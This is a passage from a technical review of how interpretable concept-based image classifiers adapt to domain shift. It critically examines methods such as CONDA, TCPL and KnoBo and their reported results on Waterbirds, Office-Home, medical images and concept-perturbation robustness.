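This pattern fits the purpose of each step. Noise shifts the scores of concepts that haven't changed, so it makes sense to return those scores to their usual values. But when a waterbird moves to land, its "water" score should change, and forcing it back removes correct information. Choi and colleagues saw this when they varied λ_frob on Waterbirds. With a weak penalty, below 1, accuracy on the worse class fell almost to zero. A penalty of 10 nearly preserved the original accuracy, so this step worked best on Waterbirds when it left the concept scores almost unchanged.

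The full method was much less sensitive to the penalty, but the published settings still differ by type of shift (0.1 for CIFAR, 2.5 for Waterbirds and 5 for MetaShift). Someone with only unlabelled images might not know which kind of shift has occurred, or might face both at once.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that outside concept models, too, the best adaptation method depends on the type of shift. Methods that adjust a network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, did well on corrupted images but were less competitive on natural shifts and on classes that differ only slightly.

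The same comparison tested streams in which images of the same class arrive close together. Existing methods stayed fairly stable but didn't use the information in the changed class frequencies. Choi and colleagues shuffled their test images, so each batch contained a mixture of classes, and they assume that class frequencies don't change much between domains. A clinic that sees mostly healthy patients one day and a run of cancer cases the next would be a harder test of CONDA than these shuffled images.

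The evidence that the added concepts help is weak. They raised accuracy by 0.4 points on noisy CIFAR-10 images and by 0.6 points on MetaShift, from 94.0% to 94.6%. MetaShift has 541 test photographs, so a gain of 0.6 points is about three more classified correctly. In the main results, the full method scored 93.7% on the same task, below the 94.0% reached without added concepts in this comparison, so scores varied between experiments by more than the gain.

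### Land as evidence for a waterbird

On Waterbirds, land concepts supported "landbird" and water concepts supported "waterbird" before adaptation. Afterwards, land concepts began to support "waterbird". Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that CONDA "successfully adapts the concept-based explanations to reflect the new correlations".

The new weights accurately show that the adapted model counts land as evidence for a waterbird, which is true of the target photographs. But adaptation has replaced one unreliable cue with its opposite. If the birds returned to their usual habitats, the adapted label predictor would be wrong for the same reason as before. Choi and colleagues compare the change to a person correcting a CBM, but a birder would correct a concept score that was false for a particular photograph, and would be unlikely to say that a forest makes a bird a waterbird.

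Calling the new explanation more interpretable assumes that an explanation should follow correlations in the current data, even if they have nothing to do with the class. It also assumes that the "land" score still measures land after CONDA has adjusted the concept's direction. Waterbirds records the background of every photograph, so researchers could check the second assumption by comparing the "land" scores with the true backgrounds before and after adaptation.

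In MetaShift's source domain, cats appear with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while every target photograph shows a shelf. After adaptation, bed concepts had less influence and shelf concepts supported both "cat" and "dog". Because shelves appear with both animals, they can't help tell them apart. The shelf concepts therefore reflect the new data without explaining why the model chose one class over the other. If a shelf concept has equal weights for the two classes, they cancel out.

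*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach for ordinary classifiers. It assumes that the features that determine the label keep the same distribution and the same relation to the label, and that only irrelevant features change. It aims to reduce the model's reliance on those irrelevant features. On Waterbirds, this would mean removing the background's influence instead of learning how it now relates to the label, and a model that succeeded would keep working if the backgrounds changed again.

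### Feathers, wings and beak

Choi and colleagues' original Waterbirds concept bank contained nothing about birds. After CONDA added five concepts, an automatic captioning method named three of them "feathers", "wings" and "beak". The paper presents this as evidence that CONDA had found the concepts missing from the bank.

Every bird has feathers, wings and a beak, so the presence of these parts can't distinguish a waterbird from a landbird. The directions could still be useful if they measured something more specific, such as the shape of the beak, but then the captions omit the detail that distinguishes the birds.

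The captioning method collects candidate phrases from the existing concept names and from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, using the search words "bird", "water" and "land". A version of CLIP scores every target image against every phrase. For each new concept, the method compares the concept's scores on all the target images with each phrase's CLIP scores on the same images. It chooses the phrase with the highest cosine similarity, provided that similarity is above 0.8.

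That threshold is much easier to pass than it looks, because the published formula doesn't subtract the averages first. CLIP gives nearly every image a moderate score for nearly every phrase. Suppose that a phrase's scores average 15 with a standard deviation of 2.5, similar to the range that Bénard and colleagues observed on another dataset. If a new concept's scores have the same average and spread but are completely unrelated to the phrase, the cosine similarity is

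15² / (15² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.97

Even if the concept's scores varied more, with a standard deviation half their average, the similarity would still be about 0.88. Passing the threshold mostly requires the scores to be positive, which L_coh encourages. Among unrelated phrases, the one whose scores vary least has the highest similarity. On a dataset of only birds, that phrase could easily be "feathers" or "beak".

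This doesn't prove that the captions are wrong. A correlation would be a fairer measure because it subtracts the averages. For a stronger test, researchers could use CUB's annotations of the same birds to check whether the "beak" score varies with any recorded feature of the beak.

Choi and colleagues found that accuracy and caption quality can diverge. In a test with concept directions taken from CLIP's text vectors, accuracy was highest with five added concepts, but the similarity between concepts and captions peaked at four. They suggest monitoring both when deciding how many concepts to add, although accuracy cannot be measured without target labels.

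*AnyBottle* (2026), which builds a concept model before deployment, chooses its additional concepts more cautiously than CONDA. It starts with a pool of concepts found without labels and adds them one at a time where the concept model disagrees with a black-box teacher. Like CONDA, it learns from another model's answers, but each concept is in the pool before the teacher's labels can influence it. CONDA creates its new directions by fitting the pseudo-labels, so they risk leakage by encoding the label itself.

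### Methods that keep the concepts fixed

Other recent methods repair a concept model without changing what its concepts mean. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He et al., 2025) looks for useful concepts whose scores are too low in a new domain and confusing concepts whose scores are too high. A mask then amplifies the useful concepts and suppresses the confusing ones before the label predictor uses them. The concept predictor doesn't change.

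The masking method needs only class labels from the new domain, for as few as four images per class. On skin and blood-cell images, He and colleagues report results comparable to fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy in the source domain. But the benefit seems uneven. In the version submitted for conference review, masking had an F1 of 22.9 on one set of white blood cell images, compared with 75.8 for fine-tuning. Masking can stop a false concept from affecting the label, but a doctor can't use it to find out which concepts are really present.

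*Tree of Concepts* (2026), which addresses clinical data that shift over time, separates the two kinds of change more strictly. A decision tree defines the concepts and then stays frozen. A neural network learns to predict these concepts, and a separate label predictor maps them to outcomes. When the relation between concepts and outcomes changes, developers can retrain the label predictor without redefining the concepts. This resembles using only CONDA's second step, but with real labels.

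Fixed concept definitions can fail when the measurements change. If a concept is "blood pressure above 140" and a hospital installs a monitor that reads 10 points too high, the same rule will wrongly mark patients whose true pressure is between 130 and 140. In that case, the concept predictor does need to adapt.

A person can also correct the model's concept predictions directly. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen et al., 2025) converts the label predictor into a small tree-based model that shows how combinations of concepts affect the label, and uses it to choose which concepts a person should check first. On four datasets, correcting the chosen concepts significantly improved performance when only a few corrections were possible. Unlike a pseudo-label, each correction also shows whether the model's concept prediction was right, because a person has looked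 at the image.

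## Adapting concepts that were learned without labels

CUDA learns its concepts from source images with concept labels, and CONDA starts from a bank of directions, most of which have names. If even the source images lack concept labels, a model has to discover its own concepts. The source images still have class labels, which largely shape the concepts it discovers.

A discovered concept is a numbered unit in the network. A person works out what it stands for by looking at the training images on which it scores highest. If unit 44 scores highest on clocks and plates, they might call it "round". Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, note that this leaves the interpretation to the user. They also describe a model, trained on dashboard-camera images, whose concepts mostly captured the background and missed red lights.

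Suppose unit 44 responds to round shapes in photographs but to thick outlines in drawings. The name "round" is then wrong for drawings, and there are no concept labels to check it against. Adaptation could even restore correct class predictions while the unit still responds to different things in the two domains.

### Extracting concepts and their relevance

*A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) was an early attempt at this problem. It extended the self-explaining neural network (SENN), a 2018 design that discovers concepts and computes how relevant each one is to a given image.

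In their model, a network F turns the image x into concept scores, and a second network H produces a relevance score for each concept. A small network A combines the two, while another small network, T, predicts the label from the concept scores alone:

ŷ = ω₁ A(F(x) ⊙ H(x)) + ω₂ T(F(x))

The symbol ⊙ means that each concept score is multiplied by its relevance. T is there to favour concepts that matter for the prediction. The two parts have equal weight for digits, and A has 80% of the weight for objects. A decoder G also tries to rebuild the image from the concept scores, which gives the basic loss

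L_basic = L_label(ŷ, y) + ‖x − G(F(x))‖² + λ‖F(x)‖₁

where the last term keeps the scores small.

H computes relevance directly from the image, so information can bypass the concept scores. If F gave every concept a score of 1 on every image, F(x) ⊙ H(x) would equal H(x), and H could classify the image without any concepts. The decoder and T discourage this extreme case, but milder leakage would be hard to notice without concept labels.

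### Contrastive learning and grounding

Contrastive learning trains F to give similar concept scores to altered copies of one image and different scores to copies of different images. If e is the concept vector of the original, e⁺ that of its altered copy and e⁻ that of a copy of another image, the loss is

L_ssl = −log [ exp(s(e, e⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(e, e⁻)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity, and τ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. If a clock has a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy and 0.1 to a copy of a chair, the ratio is exp(1.6), or about 5, and training is meant to raise it.

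The alterations follow SimCLR, a standard recipe that includes cropping and colour changes, and they teach the model to ignore those specific changes. The benefit for a new domain therefore depends on how closely the shift resembles the alterations. A shift from photographs to sketches, for example, is unlike cropping.

Prototype-based grounding deals with the two domains directly. For each class, the method keeps a prototype, which is a weighted average of concept vectors from both:

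prototype = μ × (source average) + (1 − μ) × (target average)

It uses five source images and one target image per class. A penalty, L_ground, then pulls every image's concept vector towards the prototype of its class. Suppose that clocks in photographs average (0.9, 0.1) on two concepts, the one drawing of a clock scores (0.1, 0.9), and μ is 0.5. The prototype is then (0.5, 0.5), and training moves the scores of both photographs and drawings towards it. The scores will match afterwards, even if the two units originally measured different things in photographs and drawings.

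A third penalty, L_fid, asks images of the same class and domain to have similar concepts. The full loss is

L = L_basic + β (L_ssl + λ₁ L_ground + λ₂ L_fid)

with λ₁ and λ₂ at 0.1, and β at 1 for digits and 0.5 for objects.

Choosing a target image for each class requires target labels. The appendix describes the experiments as a "3-shot setting", meaning a few labelled target images per class. This is an easier problem than the unsupervised adaptation that CUDA attempts.

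Another concern is that Sinha and colleagues set the number of concepts equal to the number of classes. A model with 65 concepts and 65 classes could activate a different concept for each class. This would keep the label loss and both similarity penalties low, but the "concepts" would just be the class labels. Only the decoder clearly pushes the concepts to carry more information than the class label.

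### Small gains in accuracy

The tests cover four image collections. The first contains digits from MNIST, USPS and SVHN. VisDA-2017 has 12 classes, shown in 3D renderings and real photographs. DomainNet and Office-Home, used here with 126 and 65 classes, both mix photographs with various kinds of artwork. The table gives the published target accuracies, in percent, averaged over all transfers in each collection. BotCL is another concept-discovery model that is also trained to give images of the same class similar concepts.

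| Collection | Transfers | Ordinary network | SENN | BotCL | Grounding only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6 | 52.3 | 48.7 | 31.7 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| VisDA | 2 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| DomainNet | 7 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| Office-Home | 12 | 66.2 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 67.3 |

The full method beats the ordinary network by about one to six points, a respectable result for a model that also has to produce concepts.

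Some of the comparison figures look wrong, however. Another baseline, an unsupervised CBM, has exactly the same accuracy as the ordinary network on all 12 Office-Home, all seven DomainNet and all six digit transfers. SENN matches the ordinary network exactly on nine of the Office-Home transfers. The full method's accuracy on Office-Home is the same with 65, 256 and 512 concepts, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as evidence that a few concepts hold all the relevant information. But separately trained networks rarely match to the last digit on even one transfer. At least some of these figures are probably not separate measurements, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

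### Concept fidelity

To evaluate the concepts themselves, Sinha and colleagues compare the sets of concepts found in two images of the same class. Their fidelity score is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, the measure that Uyterlinde and colleagues applied to clean and corrupted copies of an image. It needs a rule for when a concept counts as present, and the paper doesn't give one. The next table averages the published scores over the target domains in each collection. (The paper's headings for DomainNet and Office-Home appear to be swapped, since each lists the other's domains, and the table corrects this.)

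| Collection | SENN | BotCL | Basic loss only | Grounding only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| VisDA | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| DomainNet | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Office-Home | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Contrastive learning adds almost nothing here, and BotCL does about as well as the full method. Both models are trained for similarity within a class, so their high scores on a measure of it are unsurprising.

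A model can also have high fidelity when its accuracy is low. BotCL classified 17% of MNIST digits correctly when trained on USPS and 38% when trained on SVHN, yet its fidelity on MNIST was 0.93. The full method had a fidelity of 0.89 on SVHN, where its accuracy was 20% to 23%. Reporting the concept overlap between images of different classes, which should be much lower, would reveal whether a model finds the same concepts in every image.

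More importantly for adaptation, the score appears to compare images only within the target domain. If clocks activate units 3 and 7 in every photograph and units 5 and 9 in every drawing, fidelity is 1 in both domains, although the two explanations share no units. Applying the same measure to a photograph and a drawing of a clock would give zero. Even this cross-domain comparison would only measure whether the same units are active, which grounding also trains for.

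Not every concept should be constant within a class. Some mugs are red and others blue, and a model whose "red" concept correctly distinguishes them would score lower on fidelity.

The appendix also reports how far target concept vectors lie from the prototypes. On Office-Home, raising the grounding weight λ₁ from 0.1 to 1 cut the average distance to about 0.01, from a range of 0.18 to 0.32, but mean accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.6%. If every image were close to the prototype of its own class, and the prototypes were well separated, classification should have been nearly perfect. Strong grounding may have moved the prototypes of different classes closer together. Whatever the cause, a small distance between domains is poor evidence that the concepts are right.

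### Prototypes made from image patches

*Learning Transferable Conceptual Prototypes for Interpretable Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Gao, Ma and Xu, 2023) introduces TCPL, a method that needs no target labels. Each class has several prototypes, each meant to represent a part of the object, such as the wheel of a motorcycle.

A pretrained network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and pooling adds coarser grids for larger parts. Each prototype p is a vector of length one, which the model compares with every grid cell b:

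score = max over cells of (b · p)

A linear layer computes a weighted sum of the scores. The weights start at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for the others, and a penalty pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero. Another loss is meant to draw the best-matching patch of an image towards a prototype of the right class and away from those of other classes. The printed formula for this loss takes a minimum over similarities where this description needs a maximum, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the code.

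Source and target images share the same prototypes. From epoch 120 of 250, training replaces each prototype with the most similar patch among the source images and pseudo-labelled target images of its class. A user can therefore look at the image patch that each prototype corresponds to, which is more concrete than a direction in feature space.

TCPL makes several altered copies of each target image before it accepts a pseudo-label. The model must be more than 97% confident about the copies, most of them must get the same class as the original, and the most similar prototype must usually belong to that class. Gao and colleagues describe this last test as requiring the same prototype each time, but their formula accepts any prototype of the class, so a motorcycle passes this test even if its best match changes from the wheel to the seat.

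TCPL averaged 74.3% accuracy on Office-Home, against 73.0% for the best competitor. It also led by 1.5 points on VisDA with the smaller of two networks. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, it led by about one point but reached only 28.4%.

Accuracy depends little on learning the prototypes. When Gao and colleagues removed the two prototype losses and used another method's classifier, Office-Home accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Removing the pseudo-labels had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 71.0%. Selecting pseudo-labels by the prototype test alone lowered it to 65.1%, so resembling one of a class's prototypes is weak evidence of belonging to that class. The prototype test did help when combined with the other two tests, which gave 71.2% without it.

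### What example images can show

Gao and colleagues conclude from pictures that prototypes keep their meanings across domains. In VisDA, one aeroplane prototype highlights the fuselage in both renderings and photographs. They report no score for this consistency and no study with human judges.

The pictures show that such matches exist, but not how often they fail. The training loss wouldn't prevent failures within a class. In the paper's example of a horse, a leg prototype adds 4.09 to the class score and a belly prototype adds 4.06, with almost equal weights. If the leg prototype matched bellies in the target domain and the belly prototype matched legs, the score would hardly change and the label would still be "horse". The three prototypes in that illustration also account for only 31% of the horse's score.

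A highlighted patch may not be what the model used. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) tests this by modifying images and checking whether the similarity map changes. Even an accurate highlight doesn't show which property of the patch matters. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, suggests changing either the colour or the shape to see whether the prototype still responds. This test would be useful before moving a model from photographs to sketches, which often have no colour.

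Sinha and colleagues also rely on the highest-scoring images to interpret their concepts. One concept picks out round faces in both artwork and photographs, including alarm clocks and rotary telephones, which counts against the worry that each unit is just a class label. Another supposedly captures "samples with wings", which the longer version of the paper lists as aeroplanes and "oddly shaped cars". This interpretation is less convincing, because people who expect to find a common feature can usually name one.

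### Asking people, and testing against withheld labels

Human studies have since become more systematic, though mostly without a domain shift. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) gave 72 participants 18 questions each. Participants chose the image that best represented a concept, picked out the image that didn't belong among images of one concept, and named what a set of images had in common. De Santis and colleagues report that participants found their model's concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier models. The "generalization" in the title means accuracy on ordinary test images.

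The intruder task would adapt well to domain shift. Participants could see source images that activate a unit, then look for the intruder among target images. The intruder should come from the same class as the other target images, because participants could spot a horse among aeroplanes without understanding the concept. A good result would show that people see a consistent meaning, but not that the model uses the feature they have in mind.

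People can also repair units that mix several meanings. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users judged 80% to 88% of prototypes more consistent after the method had split them. Automatic measures are also improving. *FaCT* (2025) introduces a consistency score for discovered concepts. Its own concepts score 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of an existing type of interpretable network. It also shows randomly sampled concepts from different parts of the range, which is fairer than showing the best ones.

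A measure that depends on the model's own predictions can still mislead. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) warns that pulling features towards prototypes built from a model's predictions may "manufacture agreement". It ranks target images by their similarity to a prototype, then checks the ranking against both the model's pseudo-labels and the withheld true labels. On two collections of well-separated scenes, the prototypes mainly reinforced the model's own predictions and did measurable harm. The paper tested class prototypes, but the same check would work for concepts wherever annotations exist.

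Such annotations exist for birds. De Santis and colleagues match each discovered concept to the best-fitting annotated concept, then compute F1. A researcher could match concepts this way on CUB, keep the matches fixed, and compute F1 again on Waterbirds. A unit that matched "hooked bill" on CUB but nothing in particular on Waterbirds would have lost its meaning. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues used a dataset that allowed this test.

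### Discovering concepts in words

Newer methods often avoid unnamed units by having a language model propose concepts in words. *S²COPE* (2026) trains such a generator without human annotation, using images from a single source, the nature-photography collection iNaturalist. It reports strong transfer to other domains, and accuracy was still rising when the training set reached 1,300 unlabelled images. The concepts inherit any biases of the vision-language model that proposes them.

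A word such as "striped" means the same in every domain, but the model still has to score each image for it. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (2025) finds that scores based on CLIP can be distributed very differently across domains, and proposes erasing the concepts that are specific to one domain. Erasing them may help the classifier, but it doesn't establish that the remaining scores measure what their names describe. This is easier to check when concepts are words, because an annotator can decide whether a target image shows stripes, which nobody can do for "unit 44".

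## Whether interpretability costs robustness

A bottleneck of named concepts discards information. This should make a CBM more robust to domain shift than an ordinary network if the discarded information is mostly irrelevant detail, such as the forest behind a bird, but less robust if it includes features that the label depends on.

Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case that favours the first view. Each of k concepts is a noisy linear function of d input features, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. They compared excess error, the error above the unavoidable minimum, as the number of training examples grows:

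excess error of an independent CBM / excess error of an ordinary model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the label and the concepts. For example, with 100 features, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1 (invented values), the CBM has at most 18% of the ordinary model's excess error. But the analysis assumes that the concept list is complete and that no shift occurs, and both assumptions are in dispute.

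### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

The early evidence for the first view comes from TravelingBirds, the version of CUB that changes each species' background between training and testing. Koh and colleagues reported these error rates in 2020, shown here beside their results on ordinary CUB photographs:

| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
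|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The ordinary network is the best model on CUB and the worst on TravelingBirds. Koh and colleagues attribute this to species sharing concepts. In training, each species always appears against the same kind of background, but black beaks appear against many kinds, so the background is a less useful cue for the beak than for the species.

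The CBMs still misidentified about half the birds in TravelingBirds, and their concept error was roughly double its level on CUB. Unlike the ordinary network, they were trained on concept labels, so the benefit could come from those labels rather than the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had trained a network that learned the concepts without a bottleneck, but they left it out of the TravelingBirds comparison. They warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust.

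A later test found a much smaller benefit. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) tied the background colour of CUB photographs to the label. After the shift, an ordinary network was 27.7% accurate and an independent CBM was 30.9% accurate, a gap about as large as the spread between runs. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the ordinary network scored 76.3% and the CBM 76.2%.

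### Concepts from the medical literature

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tested the first view more thoroughly in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, using chest x-rays and images of skin lesions. They argue that image networks lack built-in assumptions suited to medical images. To support this, they trained linear classifiers on raw pixels and on the outputs of untrained networks. The classifiers did better with the network outputs on everyday photographs, but better with raw pixels on medical images.

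The KnoBo model gets its assumptions from text. GPT-4 reads passages retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research, and writes concepts as questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Each concept becomes a new search query, until the list has 150 concepts. For x-rays, a smaller language model reads the clinical reports for 377,110 images and labels which concepts each report implies. These labels train one predictor per concept. The skin images have no such reports, so GPT-4V writes captions for them.

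A language model also states whether each concept should count for or against each class. Training penalises weights W that depart from these signs:

L_prior = average of |tanh(W) − W_prior|

Every entry of W_prior is +1 or −1, and tanh keeps the learned weights between −1 and +1. If the language model labels an opacity as evidence for infection, a negative weight from opacity to infection raises the loss.

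Yang and colleagues built ten confounded datasets, each with two classes. In one, for example, all the positive training images come from one sex and all the negative ones from the other, and the test images reverse this. The other confounds are age, race or skin colour, the patient's position, the lesion's place on the body, and the hospital or data source. Average accuracies, in percent, were as follows, with ten further datasets that have no deliberate confound:

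| Model | X-ray, same confound | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, no confound | Skin, same confound | Skin, reversed | Skin, no confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear classifier on its frozen features | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Network trained on concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
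| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| LaBo, a CBM with concepts chosen per dataset | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

KnoBo was far more accurate than the fine-tuned network when the confound reversed, but the bottleneck alone can't explain this, because the other two concept models did only slightly better or slightly worse than the linear classifier. The post-hoc model used KnoBo's concept list too, though it scored the concepts with an image-text model and had a residual through which the confound could affect the predicted label.

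The network without a bottleneck is the most useful comparison because it learned from the same concept data as KnoBo. On x-rays, it gained 24 points over the linear classifier and KnoBo gained 28, so most of KnoBo's gain came from the training data. On skin images, it gained only 7 points to KnoBo's 18, so the bottleneck and the prior on the weights may have contributed more.

KnoBo's 58.8% accuracy on reversed x-rays is also close to chance, since the test classes are balanced. It scored 38.8% on the dataset confounded by age and 45.3% on the one confounded by position, so its predictions still partly depended on the confound.

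A model that ignores a misleading cue should do worse while the cue still predicts the label, so the fall in accuracy from 96.7% to 89.7% under the original confound is not clear evidence that interpretability reduces performance. The datasets without a deliberate confound are a better test. On those, KnoBo was 1.6 points behind the best model on x-rays and 6.2 points behind on skin images. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the lack of large-scale data for training the skin concept predictors.

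The choice of concepts had a large effect when the two skin classes came from different hospitals. LaBo, which selects concepts using the confounded training data, was 8.6% accurate after the reversal, compared with 27.1% for the linear classifier and 77.5% for KnoBo. A bottleneck can therefore make a model less robust if the confound influences the choice of concepts.

In the paper's x-ray tests, accuracy depended more on how well a model measured its concepts than on where the concepts came from. Average accuracy over the confounded and unconfounded tests was 73.7% with concepts from PubMed, 72.4% with concepts from textbooks and 72.9% with concepts GPT-4 proposed without reference documents. Replacing the trained concept predictors with scores from an image-text model lowered average accuracy to 69.9%.

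Two medical students rated the PubMed x-ray concepts 3.70 out of 4 for relevance but only 2.77 for whether a person could verify them in the image. The confounded tests measure only label accuracy, so they don't show whether KnoBo's explanations stayed correct.

Bénard and colleagues later varied the concept list while keeping the images and the type of model fixed. With only bird concepts, their linear Waterbirds model gained about 13 points on both reversed pairings. With only background concepts, it lost 11.1 and 7.5 points. Both models used only named concepts, so whether that restriction helped or hurt depended on which concepts were listed.

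### What the names cost

For the second view, the most direct evidence is Choi and colleagues' comparison of named concept directions with directions that an algorithm learned freely. The gap between the two estimates what it costs to insist on names. These are the accuracies before any adaptation, in percent, from source to target:

| Dataset | Linear classifier | General concept bank | GPT-3 concepts | Learned concepts |
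|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → corrupted | 93.3 → 84.1 | 92.6 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 81.2 | 96.3 → 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 → corrupted | 66.7 → 55.3 | 66.0 → 51.5 | 68.4 → 52.2 | 83.9 → 72.3 |
| Waterbirds | 97.4 → 54.1 | 97.8 → 32.0 | 98.8 → 46.2 | 98.8 → 45.0 |
| MetaShift | 97.3 → 80.4 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 98.0 → 83.7 | 97.2 → 90.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 92.1 → 93.7 | 89.1 → 89.7 | 94.2 → 91.8 | 97.0 → 95.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the GPT-3 model was one point behind the learned one on clean images but 8.5 points behind on corrupted ones. A developer who compared the two on clean images before deployment would have missed nearly all of that difference. On CIFAR-100, most of the gap already existed on clean images, so it mainly reflects lower accuracy rather than lower robustness.

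The linear classifier is a doubtful baseline for measuring the accuracy lost by naming concepts. It suggests a smaller loss, since its 84.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 is only 1.5 and 2.9 points above the two named models. But in Choi and colleagues' formula, a concept model is a linear function of the features, so a linear classifier could copy any of these models exactly. Yet it trails the learned model by 17 points on clean CIFAR-100. Either the linear classifier was poorly trained, or the learned model contains something the formula omits. If the formula is right, the learned model's 89.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 is a better estimate of what the features allow, and naming the concepts lowers accuracy by 7 to 9 points.

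The GPT-3, learned and general-bank models were all less accurate than the linear classifier on Waterbirds and more accurate than it on MetaShift. The concept names don't seem to explain the lower accuracy on Waterbirds, since the GPT-3 model did slightly better there than the learned one. Both were far ahead of the general bank, which had no bird concepts.

Xu and colleagues' results for adapted models are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds-200, GH++, which has no concepts, was 79.9% accurate, compared with 75.9% for CUDA. The two models also align domains differently, so the bottleneck didn't necessarily cause the four-point gap. An ordinary domain-adversarial network, which aligns domains more like CUDA does, scored 67.2%, but it was trained without CUDA's concept labels. Training GH++ on those labels, with and without a bottleneck, would separate the effect of the bottleneck from that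 of the labels.

### Changing the concepts in a generated image

In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest that earlier studies disagreed because they measured different things. Some found that a CBM's label predictions withstand attack better than an ordinary network's, and others that the concepts inside a CBM are easy to disturb, but both can be true of the same model.

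To separate the two, they used an image generator that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The generator was StyleGAN for birds and BigGAN for RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten everyday classes and 18 labelled attributes. They placed a concept autoencoder inside each generator. It converts the generator's internal features into a pair of numbers per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and converts these numbers back into features so the generator can finish the picture.

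This allows two kinds of change. Geometric changes add noise to the latent vector. Semantic changes pick some concepts at random and swap each one's two numbers, so that the generator draws, for example, a bird with a different wing colour. Zhang and colleagues gave the original and changed pictures to a ResNet-50 classifier and to a post-hoc CBM built on the same type of network. They kept only pictures whose original version both models labelled the same way.

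The main measure is how often a model's label changes. The table gives part of the bird results, where the generator had 15 concepts:

| Change to the picture | Concepts changed in the picture | Labels changed, ResNet | Labels changed, CBM | Movement of the CBM's concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| Latent noise 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 4.08 |
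| One concept swapped | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| Five concepts swapped | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| Ten concepts swapped | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

The CBM changed its label slightly more often in all nine settings tested. After correction for multiple tests, only the difference for five swapped concepts was statistically significant. The tests resampled pictures but did not retrain the models, so even that result might not hold for another pair of models.

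Label changes depended more closely on how far the CBM's concept scores moved than on how many concepts changed in the picture. Latent noise of 0.5 changed fewer concepts than swapping five of them, but it moved the scores further and changed more labels. Zhang and colleagues describe the concept scores as comparatively stable even when ten concepts change. We can't conclude that from the figure of 4.46 without a reference, such as the typical distance between the scores of two different species.

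A model can be right to change its label when an image is altered. If a generator redraws a crow with five different attributes, the bird may no longer be a crow, and keeping the label "crow" would ignore the evidence. Even the latent noise changed some concepts, so neither kind of change is a purely low-level shift. These experiments measure how sensitive a model's answer is, and a CBM is partly meant to be sensitive to real changes in concepts.

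### Guarantees and attacks

Zhang and colleagues also used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of an input and takes a vote. If the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the vote cannot change for any latent perturbation smaller than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.13. In practice the method uses confidence bounds on the two probabilities.

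On birds at this noise level, the average radius was 0.103 for the ResNet and 0.092 for the CBM. Under a similar guarantee for swapped concepts, the average certified number of swaps was close to zero for both.

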